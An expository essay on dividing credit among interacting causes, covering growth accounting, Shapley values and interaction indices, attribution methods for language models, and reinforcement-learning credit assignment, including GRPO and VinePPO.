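In *Research on Productivity Growth and Productivity Differences*, Richard Nelson (1981) objected more generally to dividing credit among inputs that make each other more productive. According to *Technology and Growth*, a review of his collected essays in Issues in Science and Technology, Nelson argued that new equipment brings new technology into use and educated workers help that technology spread, so the growth of each input raises the value of the others. He compared dividing the credit to asking how much of a cake's flavour comes from each ingredient. A baker can find out what a little more sugar would do, but can't divide the whole flavour among sugar, flour and milk.

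Nelson's argument is the same as Mill's, except that Nelson grants the baker the effect of a small change. Growth accounting adds up the effects of such changes. If better-educated workers make machines more valuable, machines earn more, and the next increase in capital gets more credit. Prices therefore already reflect the interaction between inputs, and Callaghan goes too far in writing that growth accounting assumes it is negligible. The method does leave out any influence of one input on the growth of another, and in this respect Abramovitz is right that it treats the sources of growth as independent.

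Callaghan reviews a long dispute over the rapid growth of South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. Some economists concluded from growth accounts that investment and education explained most of it, and that productivity growth in Singapore was close to zero. Others argued that these countries grew because they learned to use foreign technology. The two explanations are compatible if the machines these countries invested in were of little use without the learning, and people couldn't learn without the machines. A growth account can't show this dependence, and it may encourage economists to treat a joint cause as two rival ones.

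Defenders make modest claims for the method. *Notes on Growth Accounting* (Barro, 1998) describes it as a preliminary step, before economists ask what made the inputs and technology grow. Jonathan Temple, whom Callaghan cites, values growth models as thought experiments that hold some things constant. *An Agenda for Formal Growth Theory* (Nelson, 1994) notes that Abramovitz had already written in 1952 that using new knowledge almost always requires investment. So economists who did the accounting often knew about the problem. The greater risk is that readers will see "two-thirds due to technology" and conclude that growth would have continued at a third of its rate without it.

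### Strong complements and large changes

How wrong such a reading is depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 percent. An elasticity of 1 gives the production function used above, with constant income shares. An elasticity of zero means firms need the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

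Take an elasticity of ½, with two inputs that both start at 1 and each earn half of all income. Output is then

Y = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ K + ½ ÷ L)

Suppose K changes tenfold while L stays the same. Forecasting output from the initial shares means assuming that each 1 percent change in K will still change output by half a percent.

| | Output forecast from initial shares | Actual output | Final income share of K |
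|---|---|---|---|
| K rises to 10 | 3.16 | 1.82 | 9% |
| K stays at 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| K falls to 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 91% |

The forecast overstates output whether K rises or falls. When K becomes plentiful, L limits output, and further increases in K add little. When K becomes scarce, K limits output instead. A growth account that updates the shares at every moment would explain both changes exactly after they happened, but the initial share would still poorly predict the effect of a large change.

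When inputs are used in fixed proportions, even credit based on the historical path can depend on tiny differences in that path. Suppose left and right shoes both increase from 1 to 2, and output is the number of pairs. If there are always slightly more left shoes than right ones along the way, an extra left shoe never adds a pair, so right shoes get all the credit. Left shoes get all of it if there are always slightly more right shoes instead. The two paths can be so close together that no data could tell them apart.

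Economists call an input that holds back everything else a weak link. Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of 1993 takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The seal's price was no guide to the damage its failure would do. If a product needs ten tasks to go right and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of products work. If one of those tasks succeeds only half the time, at most half of the products work, however well the other nine tasks go.

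The same problem affects whole industries. Hulten's theorem, from *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (Hulten, 1978), gives the effect of a small productivity change in one industry on national output. In an efficient economy, the effect equals the size of the change times the industry's sales as a fraction of GDP. Electricity and restaurants would therefore matter equally if their sales were equal. That may be true of a 1 percent change, but losing half the electricity supply would stop factories, hospitals and most restaurants.

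David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended the theorem to larger shocks in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). The first-order rule uses an industry's sales share before the shock. They added a second-order term for how that share changes, which depends on how easily buyers can substitute other goods and how quickly workers and capital can move. When substitution is difficult, a damaged industry's share rises as the damage grows, so each further loss reduces total output by more than the last. In their model, the second-order term almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

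## The view that the interaction should be reported, not divided

A share of credit often predicts large changes badly because it mixes what an input does alone with part of what it does only in combination. MacLeod and colleagues prefer to measure these separately, crediting each cause with what it does alone and each group of causes, as a whole, with its joint effect.

These items are the Harsanyi dividends (named after the economist John Harsanyi), which the Shapley value divides equally among the members of each group. For any group of causes S,

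dividend(S) = sum, over every subset T of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

The term for a set S of causes is an alternating sum of the values v of its subsets, including S itself and the empty set. For one cause, the term is what that cause adds alone, and for two, it is their interaction. For three, it is v(all three), minus the values of the three pairs, plus the values of the three single causes, minus v(none).

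| | First alone | Second alone | Joint | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five times six | 4 | 5 | 20 | 14, 15 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½, ½ |
| Additive | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½, ½ |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0, 0 |

AND, OR and the additive case have the same Shapley values but different dividends. The dividends also lose no information because, as Belahcen and Mussard note, adding up the dividends of every group inside a set of causes gives the full change in the outcome when those causes are present. The table therefore also gives the effect of removing the first cause when both are present. The outcome falls by that cause's own dividend plus the joint one, which is 0 + 1 = 1 for AND and 1 − 1 = 0 for OR.

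The effect of a cause "alone" still depends on whether we start with both causes absent or both present. Suppose we start with both present and list losses from removal instead of gains from addition. Five times six then gives 24 for x, 25 for y and −20 for the pair. AND gives 1, 1 and −1, exactly like OR in the table, because an AND fails if either of its inputs fails. The sign of the joint term is therefore hard to interpret unless readers are told whether it describes gains or losses.

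Some simple mechanisms also produce very long lists of dividends. An OR of three causes has a dividend of 1 for each cause, −1 for each pair and 1 for all three. An OR of ten causes has 1,023 nonzero dividends. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) therefore describes language models with a mixture of AND and OR terms. An OR term counts when any member of its group is present, so a single term describes the ten-cause OR. But the same outcome can then be written in several ways, so researchers need another rule to choose among them, such as preferring the shortest list.

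### Indices that stop at pairs

Researchers usually limit the size of the groups they report, often to two. The main interaction indices differ in how they handle the joint effects of larger groups. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for three of these indices. An AND of three causes shows the difference, because its only nonzero dividend is the one for all three causes together, which equals 1.

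| | Each cause | Each pair | Sum of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Faithful Shapley index | −⅙ | ½ | 1 |

The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over the sets of other causes that might be present. Here the interaction is 0 without the third cause and 1 with it, so the average is ½. Single causes get their ordinary Shapley values. Together, the single and interaction values add up to more than the whole effect because joint effects are counted more than once. In five times six, the single causes get 14 and 15 and their interaction gets 20, for a sum of 49.

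The Shapley–Taylor index keeps the dividends of single causes unchanged and divides the dividend of any larger group equally among the pairs inside it. The faithful Shapley index assigns causes and pairs the numbers that best predict all the coalition values, while matching the baseline and the whole effect exactly. For the three-cause AND, the best fit gives each cause negative credit, although none of them ever lowers the outcome. It still predicts −⅙ when one cause is present and ⅙ when two are, although the true outcome is 0 in both cases.

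For five times six, both indices give 4, 5 and 20 because there are no groups larger than two. With three or more causes, the same dispute can arise over how to divide the joint effects of larger groups. The dispute matters little if those groups contribute almost nothing, which researchers can test by checking how well the single causes and pairs predict the outcomes of other combinations.

### Comparing an input with the average

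Dividends require a single baseline. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) instead uses a collection of typical inputs and gives two measures, one for the collection as a whole and one for a particular input.

The first is the generalized cumulant. For two inputs, it is

average interaction = average output on real pairs − average output on shuffled pairs

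A real pair takes both inputs from the same example, and a shuffled pair takes them from different ones. If the model multiplies its inputs, the average output on real pairs minus the average on shuffled pairs is the covariance, the usual measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. With three inputs, there are five ways to choose which of them share an example. A researcher estimates the average output for each arrangement by sampling and combines the five averages.

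The second measure, the generalized Wick product, is the part of the output on a particular input that remains after accounting for the overall average and for each input separately. When the model multiplies x and y, it is

interaction = (x − average x) × (y − average y) − covariance of x and y

If x and y both average 1 and have no covariance, inputs of 5 and 6 give an interaction of 4 × 5 = 20, the same as the dividend. If their covariance is 3, the interaction falls to 17. The average output rises from 1 to 4, x and y still contribute 4 and 5 separately, and the four parts add up to 30. The interaction is smaller because x and y tend to be high together in this collection, so finding them both high is less surprising.

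MacLeod and colleagues hoped to use such measurements to monitor AI systems. If the components of a model in use interact in a way they never did while people were checking it closely, the model may be doing something new, even if the attribution to each component has hardly changed.

They also warn that researchers who don't measure interactions are assuming there are none. MacLeod and colleagues suggest a quick check: ablate several components together and compare the result with the sum of the separate ablations. A mismatch proves that the components interact, but they may interact even if the results match. For example, suppose an output is the sum of an AND and an OR, each with two inputs of its own. Removing the four inputs separately gives losses of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Removing all four together gives a loss of 2, which equals the sum because the two interactions cancel out.

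### Credit as a range

Economists who study pay gaps sometimes report the interaction as a separate item. Suppose men in a company average 12 years of experience and earn $2 an hour for each year, while women average 10 years and earn $1.50 for each. Average pay is then $24 an hour for men and $15 for women, a gap of $9. The difference in experience, at the women's rate, accounts for $3. The difference in rates, at the women's level of experience, accounts for $5. The remaining $1 arises because men have both more experience and a higher rate. Two-part versions add that dollar to one of the other items, which makes the table simpler but hides the choice of which item to add it to.

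Weitze accepts that people will go on asking for shares, and proposes reporting the whole range of defensible ones. The theory covers two causes that are each either present or absent, where the first may influence whether the second occurs. For example, seeing the Kaepernick advertisement might lead a customer to see the Williams one. Weitze splits the combined effect into five parts:

- what the first cause does alone
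- what the second cause does alone, if it would have occurred anyway
- what the second cause does alone, if it occurred only because of the first
- the interaction, if the second cause would have occurred anyway
- the interaction, if the second cause occurred only because of the first

The first two parts belong entirely to one cause. The other three are joint, and each can be assigned to either cause or split between them in any proportion.

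Weitze also derives this rule from four conditions. Credit must scale and add in the same way as the outcome. A cause with no effect must get no credit. A cause must not get negative credit if its effects are always helpful and are at least as large with the other cause as without it. The rule must treat the first cause consistently whether it prevents the second or brings it about. A division meets these conditions if and only if it follows the five-part rule. The conditions allow many divisions because, unlike Shapley's axioms, they don't require equal shares for causes that play equal roles.

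Five times six can illustrate the rule, although its inputs are numbers and not events in a sequence. If y would have risen anyway, the range is 4 to 24 for x, as before, and 5 to 25 for y. If y rose only because x did, the 5 that y adds alone is also a joint effect, so the range for x widens to 4 to 29 and the range for y becomes 0 to 25. The Shapley value doesn't settle how to divide this indirect effect either. Weitze shows that one version holds the second cause fixed when the first is removed and gives the second the whole indirect effect, while another lets the second cause respond and splits the effect equally.

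The ranges show how credit depends on the choice of shares, but unlike the dividends, they don't show whether the causes need each other or can replace each other. In an AND, each cause has no effect of its own and gets between none and all of a joint effect of 1, so its credit ranges from 0 to 1. In an OR, each cause has an effect of 1 on its own and gets between none and all of a joint effect of −1, so its credit also ranges from 0 to 1.

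Estimating the ranges from data is also difficult. If researchers assign both ads at random, they override any influence that seeing the first has on seeing the second. Weitze instead recommends randomising who is eligible to see each ad and assuming that the average joint effects have a known sign. The estimated ranges were wide in an earlier experiment on how framing affects people's views, but narrow in an experiment on early-childhood programmes, mainly because the latter's design ruled out most joint effects in advance.

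### Breaking down an existing attribution

In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) keep one number per feature and show how much of it comes from interactions by attributing the attribution. They start with a feature's attribution when every other feature is masked, which is what the feature does alone. They then restore the other features one at a time, record how the attribution changes, and average the change from restoring each feature over all orders. The parts always sum to the original attribution. For the product of x = 5 and y = 6, x's Shapley value of 14 splits into 4 from x alone and 10 from the presence of y.

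The breakdown works with any attribution method that can run on masked inputs. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₁x₂², with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and a baseline of zero. The output is 5, of which 1 comes from x₁ alone and 4 from the interaction. If the original method is the Shapley value, the breakdown splits the 4 equally, and if the original method is integrated gradients, it gives x₁ a third and x₂ two-thirds. In both cases x₂ correctly gets no separate effect, whereas an older approach, applying the Shapley value twice, gives it a separate effect of 1. The new breakdown is still a compromise, because it identifies the interaction but then divides it using the original method.

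Baniecki and colleagues tested their breakdown on models that measure how well a text matches a picture. They put four labelled images in a grid, named some of the objects in the text, and scored how much of the interaction fell between each word and the right image. Random guessing scores 0.25. For CLIP with all four objects named, three ordinary attribution methods scored 0.25, and their broken-down versions scored between 0.84 and 0.90. With only one object named, the best ordinary method scored 0.77, and its broken-down version scored 0.84. Most of the improvement therefore came from matching several words to several images, which a single map of important image regions can't do. The evidence for language models is weaker, since they describe that part as a showcase of a few prompts.

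### Searching for the few large interactions

The most obvious objection to reporting every joint effect is that there are too many. A prompt of 100 words has about 10³⁰ possible groups of words. Even if someone could measure every group, the errors would accumulate. The dividend of a ten-word group adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if each output has an independent random error of the same typical size, the error in the dividend is about 32 times as large as the error in a single output.

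Defenders reply that most joint effects may be negligible. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reproduces a model's outputs on masked prompts with very little error using only the largest 3 to 5 percent of interactions, though for ten words, 5 percent is still about 50 interactions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also finds a few large interactions and many near zero, in samples of 20 inputs. The assumption that few interactions are large makes a search practical, but how far it holds for trained networks in general is a separate question.

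*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds interactions among as many as about 1,000 inputs, where earlier methods could handle about 20. It masks many combinations of words, chosen using a code designed to correct errors in transmitted messages. If only a few interactions are large, the changes in the output are enough to identify them. In the film review phrase "never fails to impress", methods that score single words give positive credit to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX finds that the two words work together as a double negative.

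Kang and colleagues measured each explanation's accuracy by how well it predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random maskings of each text. On long inputs, SPEX was up to about 20 percent more accurate than methods that give each input one number. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction it found consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

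Another example is an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, got it wrong 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP assigned the most blame to the two occurrences of the word "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests much more clearly than a list of blamed words would that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

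SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs. Butler and colleagues developed ProxySPEX, which needs roughly a tenth as many. It trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's outputs when inputs are masked, then extracts the interactions from the trees. The team tested it on film reviews and reading passages of 256 to 512 words, articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned pictures with 60 to 85 words and image patches. ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs about 15 to 25 percent better than a regression that assigns one number to each input. About 200 interaction terms were enough for the two tasks where the team checked.

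ProxySPEX assumes that a large interaction among inputs usually comes with large interactions among smaller groups of the same inputs. In two tasks, the interactions among smaller groups were present more than 80 percent of the time. This is partly because the method describes outputs as sums of exclusive-or patterns, which are less sensitive to noise than dividends. A three-word AND has only one nonzero dividend, but as exclusive-or patterns it has equally large terms for all three words together, each pair and each single word. The terms for smaller groups therefore don't show that those groups have any effect on their own. Butler and colleagues found that the trees perform poorly on artificial examples where large interactions appear without interactions among smaller groups.

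### Readers who want one number

A long list of joint effects is hard to use even when it is accurate. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand is slow, and Baniecki and colleagues write that interactions place a greater mental burden on the user. Reporting a joint effect would also be a poor choice if people could understand it only by assigning part of it to each cause.

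Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, in *Plural causes*, give some evidence that people don't need to divide an interaction among its causes. They showed 356 participants a game with three urns, where the chances of drawing a coloured ball were 5, 50 and 95 percent. A player drew three balls and needed at least two coloured ones to win. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the player won because of each single draw and each pair of draws.

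People rated the 50 percent urn highest among single causes and gave the other two similar ratings. If they had judged a pair by adding or averaging the ratings of its members, they would have rated the two pairs containing the 50 percent urn about equally. Instead, they rated its pair with the 95 percent urn higher. Those two draws together are the usual way to win, so the pair's rating reflected how closely winning depended on both draws as a unit. Across the three pairs, the ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with a model that treats each pair as one cause, and −0.65 with the average of the single ratings.

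In a second experiment, players could win with two balls of one colour or two of another. Participants tended to dislike explanations that combined one ball of each colour, even after allowing for how much the result depended on those balls. This suggests that people look for groups of causes that match how the outcome came about, which is what a list of interactions is meant to provide. The experiments are good evidence that people can think of a pair as one cause. But they involved only three or four causes, with rules that participants knew, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone could make sense of 200 interactions in a language model.

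A list of interactions doesn't provide the shares needed to divide a bonus or a bill. But people often want one number because they have a decision to make, and Weitze points out that the best decision can be clear even when the range of credit is wide. Suppose a company's profits are 1 with neither of two ads, 5 with only the first, 6 with only the second and 30 with both, and the company is thinking of cancelling the first. If customers would see the second ad anyway, cancelling the first would reduce profits by 24, however the company divides the 20 that comes from the interaction.

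## The view that credit is whatever improves the next decision: reinforcement learning

An agent in reinforcement learning only has to decide what to do next, like the company deciding whether to cancel an ad. It gives each action a number, makes actions with positive numbers more likely and those with negative numbers less likely, and tries again. On this view, the numbers are right if these changes improve the agent's behaviour, whether or not the numbers are fair shares of the result.

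The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave an early statement of the problem in 1961, when he wrote that learning depends on "distributing credit for success of a complex strategy among the many decisions" behind it (quoted in Li, Lee and Bareinboim, *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, 2026). In 1988 Richard Sutton described temporal-difference learning, in which an agent keeps forecasting its final result and can learn whenever the forecast changes. For example, a chess player who loses a queen can tell before the game ends that something went wrong.

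### Return, value and advantage

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a game of chess. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, give the standard definitions:

- The return is the total reward from a given point to the end of the episode.
- The value of a situation is the average return from there if the agent keeps to its current policy.
- The advantage of an action is the average return after taking it, minus the value of the situation in which the agent took it.

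Many systems also count later rewards for less, a practice called discounting. The formulas here leave it out.

The policy gradient is the direction in which to adjust the policy so that its average return rises fastest:

policy gradient = average over episodes of the sum, over all steps, of advantage × gradient of log(probability of the action taken)

The last term is the adjustment that makes the action more likely, so a positive advantage raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it.

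Agents don't know the true values, so they have to estimate them. They can then calculate a prediction error after every step:

prediction error = reward + value of the new situation − value of the old situation

If an action has only one possible result, its prediction error equals its advantage. Otherwise, the error also includes luck. A poker player who calls with a poor hand and then draws the card they need has a positive prediction error but made a bad decision.

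The prediction errors in an episode telescope, meaning that all the values in between cancel out:

sum of prediction errors = return − value of the starting situation

For example, if a player's chance of winning goes from 50 percent to 70 to 40, and the player then wins, the errors are +20, −30 and +60 points. They sum to 50 points, the difference between the final 100 percent and the original forecast. The errors therefore meet the adding-up condition, with the policy's average result as the baseline.

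They also divide the credit in order of time. Each action gets what it adds to the expected result, given the earlier actions and assuming the agent chooses later ones as it usually does. This resembles a bank's forecast walk, except that the order is chronological.

### A lock that needs two right actions

Suppose a lock pays 1 if the agent gets two actions right in a row, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets the first right with probability q and the second with probability p. The value is qp at the start, p after a right first action and 0 after a wrong one. When the lock opens, the credits are

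credit for the first action = p − qp = p(1 − q)

credit for the second action = 1 − p

| Chance of getting the first right (q) | Chance of getting the second right (p) | Credit for the first | Credit for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ½ | ¼ | ½ |
| ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lock is the same AND in every row, but the credits change because they measure how much better this attempt went than the agent's usual attempts. Once the agent has mastered the second action, it has nothing left to learn there, so that action's credit falls to zero, even though a mistake would still lose the whole reward. Ablation to a wrong action gives each action full credit in every row, and the Shapley value with two wrong actions as the baseline gives each action half.

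An agent can learn the same thing from different credits. One alternative is to subtract the starting value from the return and give the whole difference to both actions. Here are the two rules when q and p are both ½. After a wrong first action, the agent still takes a second action, which has no effect.

| What the agent did | Frequency | Prediction errors | Same credit for both actions |
|---|---|---|---|
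| Both right | ¼ | ¼, ½ | ¾, ¾ |
| First right, second wrong | ¼ | ¼, −½ | −¼, −¼ |
| First wrong | ½ | −¼, 0 | −¼, −¼ |

How strongly a rule pushes the agent towards the right action is measured by the average credit over episodes, with the sign flipped when the action was wrong. This average is ¼ for both actions under both rules. The second rule gives out 1½ in credit for a success that beat expectations by only ¾, but that doesn't make it wrong on this view.

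The rule is noisier because it gives a right first action ¾ or −¼ depending on what the agent does next, whereas the action's prediction error is always ¼. Steadier credit helps an agent learn from fewer episodes, provided its value estimates are accurate.

The lock also shows why complementary actions are hard to learn, since improving either one helps little until the agent is good at the other. The chance of opening the lock is q × p, so the gain from a small increase in either probability is proportional to the other. If both are 50 percent, an extra percentage point on either action adds half a point to the chance of success. If both are 1 percent, it adds a hundredth of a point, and learning stalls because the lock opens only once in 10,000 attempts.

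Longer locks make the problem worse. When a lock with n actions opens, the credit for each action is the chance of getting it wrong times the chance of getting all the later ones right. If each of ten actions has a ½ chance of being right, the last gets a credit of ½, the one before it gets ¼, and the first gets 1/1,024. The gradient for each action is proportional to the chance of getting the other nine right, which is 1/512. The simplest form of temporal-difference learning also adds a delay, because it carries the effect of a reward back only one step per episode.

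Better credit assignment can reduce noise and delay, but it can't make the true gradient larger. An agent that almost never opens the lock needs another kind of help, such as a demonstration or an easier version of the task.

### Looking back from the reward

One way to handle delayed rewards is to reward the agent earlier. RUDDER, which Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a model to predict the final return from the part of the episode seen so far. The credit for each step is the change in that prediction, as Zhang (2026) explains in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models. The agent receives this credit as a reward, so an early action that makes success more likely is rewarded immediately.

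RUDDER relies on its model to detect progress before the reward arrives. Li and colleagues object that it also mixes skill with luck. If the agent takes a pointless action just as a coin lands in its favour, the predicted return rises and the action gets the credit.

Hindsight credit assignment, also from 2019, takes the probability that the agent took an action, given what happened later, and divides it by the action's original probability. In the lock with even chances, a right first action had a probability of ½ beforehand and is certain once we know that the lock opened, so the ratio is 2. If the agent also chose at random whether to whistle, knowing that the lock opened would not change the probability that it had whistled, so the ratio would be 1.

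Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, build on this idea with counterfactual contribution analysis. They measure how much an action raised the probability of a rewarding outcome:

contribution = P(outcome given the situation and action) ÷ P(outcome given the situation) − 1

By Bayes' rule, this is the hindsight ratio minus 1, so whistling gets 0 and each right action in the lock gets 1.

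Both methods need a good model of these probabilities and a suitable description of the outcome. If the description is so detailed that it reveals whether the agent whistled, whistling gets a high ratio despite having no effect. If it is too vague, it can't separate a skilful success from a lucky one. Counterfactual contribution analysis compares probabilities across many episodes. Despite its name, it doesn't work out what would have happened in one particular episode if the agent had acted differently.

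### Replaying an episode with different actions

Li and colleagues do try to work out what would have happened in a particular episode. Their method treats the actions as players in a game and divides the result among them with the Shapley value:

1. Record an episode and its return.
2. Choose a set of actions to replace with fresh choices from a baseline policy, usually the agent's own.
3. Replay the episode in a simulator. As long as the replay matches the recording, reuse the recorded actions and chance events. Where it departs from the recording, draw new ones.
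4. Subtract the replay's return from the recorded return. The average difference is the effect of that set of actions.
5. Calculate each action's Shapley value from the effects of the sets.

For a successful attempt at the two-step lock, replacing the first action loses 1 − q on average, replacing the second loses 1 − p, and replacing both loses 1 − qp. The Shapley values are therefore ½(1 − q)(1 + p) and ½(1 − p)(1 + q). When p = q = ½, each action gets ⅜, whereas prediction errors give them ¼ and ½. In the ten-step lock, every action gets about 0.1, which for the first action is roughly a hundred times its prediction error. This roughly equal split is useful to an agent that has succeeded only once and needs to learn every step from that success.

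Reusing the recorded chance events removes much of the noise. In one of the paper's examples, the return is 100 if a coin lands heads, plus 1 if the agent chooses the right action. The action's effect is hard to see across separate episodes because the coin flip varies, but with the flip held fixed, choosing the right action raises the return by exactly 1.

Li and colleagues also state that their credits leave the average policy gradient unchanged. But their proof uses the total credit for the episode, and the result doesn't always hold when each action gets only its own share. In the two-step lock with even chances, the average gradient for the first action is still ¼, but for the second it falls to 3/16. The gradient still points in the right direction, so the agent would learn to open the lock, but the credits do more than reduce the gradient's noise.

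They built the credits into PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They also made the agent revisit stored episodes more often if they contained actions with large credits. They compared the result with ordinary PPO, the simpler algorithm REINFORCE, and eight earlier credit methods, including the three described above.

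The first test separates skill from luck. The agent takes 100 actions, and with the first it chooses between a skill branch and a luck branch. On the skill branch, the reward is 1 if the last action is right and 0 otherwise. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines whether the agent gets a similar reward or 0. The other actions have no effect. A skilled agent should choose the skill branch, but an agent that picks its last action at random does equally well on either branch, so the advantage of choosing the skill branch is zero at first.

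Without added noise, several older methods matched or beat the new one. The researchers then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, which gives the total return a standard deviation of nearly 30. With this noise, the new method beat all the others, and PPO and REINFORCE failed. In a related test where only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise was even larger, the new method succeeded in every run, REINFORCE in about 58 percent and PPO in about 5 percent.

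The second test is a lock of 5 to 25 steps. At every step the agent can continue towards a reward of 1 or stop and take slightly less than half as much. Every run began with one successful episode in memory, so the test measured how well each method learns from a known success, not how well it finds one. Only the new method kept working beyond ten steps, and every other method had failed by fifteen. But its success rate fell on the longest locks, where random replacements almost always break the sequence.

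Both parts of the method were necessary on the lock. The Shapley credits failed without the preference for important stored episodes, because failures crowded out the one success. Ordinary PPO with prioritised memory failed too. The agent needed fewer episodes than its rivals, but it replayed each one 16 times to compute the credits, so it did not need fewer simulated steps overall. With a single replay per episode, as in the test of skill and luck, the savings in episodes outweighed the extra simulation.

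In a third experiment, an agent in a small grid had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which took 13 steps. Nearly every step got similar credit when the agent was compared with a random one. When it was compared with an agent that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the moves after the door got almost no credit, because that agent would have made them anyway.

These tasks are small and artificial, and the method needs a simulator that can restart from any point. The results are good evidence that sharing credit across a whole sequence can speed up learning when rewards are late and noisy, but they don't show that it would do so in a large task.

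### One reward for thousands of tokens

Text is easy to restart, since a language model can continue any unfinished passage. This makes language models a natural place to test detailed credit. In training on mathematics, a model typically writes hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a checker awards 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model write several solutions to the same problem and calculates

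credit for every token in a solution = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight solutions are right, every token in those two gets a credit of about 1.73, and every token in the other six gets about −0.58. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that these credits rank whole solutions but can't distinguish a crucial step from filler in the same solution.

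Giving every token the same credit is the "same credit for both actions" rule from the lock, with a change of scale. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) makes the connection through telescoping, since a solution's credit is the scaled sum of all the changes in its chance of success as the model writes it. With a large enough group, the average update has the same direction as one based on separate credit for each token, so the main argument for separate credit is that it reduces noise.

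Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how much this helps. Their method, VinePPO, stops at each step of a solution, has the model write nine continuations from that point, and uses the fraction that reach the right answer as the value. A step's advantage is the change in value from before the step to after it. Most steps had little or no advantage. In one example, the model always solved the problem once it had written a single key step, so nothing it wrote later affected its chances.

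Ordinary PPO uses a second neural network to estimate these values. When Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this network on picking the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. VinePPO achieved higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on two sets of maths problems. It also reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and two-thirds of the time PPO took with a 7-billion-parameter model.

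The comparison with GRPO is less clear because it gave each method the same number of solutions to learn from and didn't count VinePPO's extra continuations. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted such continuations in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They split each solution into six segments and estimated the value at each of the five cuts from four continuations. These continuations made up 91 percent of the text the model generated. The table gives the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this step-level credit, relative to ordinary GRPO.

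| Held equal | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

For the same number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates and the step-level method made 50. Using one continuation per cut narrowed the gap to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal time. So step-level credit made each update more useful, but in this setting, using the computation for more updates worked better.

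Singh and colleagues instead got a small gain by choosing better problems. If the solutions in a group are all right or all wrong, the credits are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Learning stalled in the lock example for the same reason. With a 1 percent chance of getting each of two steps right, only about one group of eight solutions in 1,250 would contain a success. Training mainly on problems that the model was likely to solve about half the time improved accuracy by 1.7 points for one model and 0.8 for another, using the same number of tokens.

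Detailed credit may be more useful in longer tasks. A model that browses websites or repairs software can take a hundred turns and generate hundreds of thousands of tokens before it gets a reward. Zhang describes CARL, a method that updates the model only at the decisions it was most uncertain about. In its developers' tests, CARL matched the results of full training with 72 percent fewer updates.

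These longer tasks are also harder to replay, because a website may have changed since the first visit. Zhang shows that a written record may not even be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a database has two hidden settings, and an agent always succeeds by using one type of search under the first setting and another under the second. The first search might work under both settings and the second only under its own, or the reverse. The record would be the same either way, but the first search is the better choice in one case and the worse choice in the other. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to restore the original setting and try the other search.

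### Learning speed as a test of explanation

Testing whether credits help an agent learn has an advantage over appealing to fairness, because the test can show that a method of assigning credit is unhelpful. But it can't determine how large each credit should be. Adding the same amount to the credit for every action available in a situation leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, because the effects of the additions cancel out. An agent could therefore learn the right behaviour from credits that would be absurd as an explanation. If it learns faster from one set of credits than another, the first set may be less noisy or require less computation.

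Training can also go badly when the credit is accurate, so a poor result doesn't prove that the credits misdescribed the steps. Singh and colleagues found that when they weighted step-level credit very heavily, accuracy fell from 25 to 12 percent during training. Yet the part of each update that came from distinguishing steps within a solution still pointed almost exactly in the direction of improvement given by a separate estimate. The model's behaviour had moved much further from its starting point than in runs with a lower weight, which suggests that it had been optimized too aggressively for the step-level credits.

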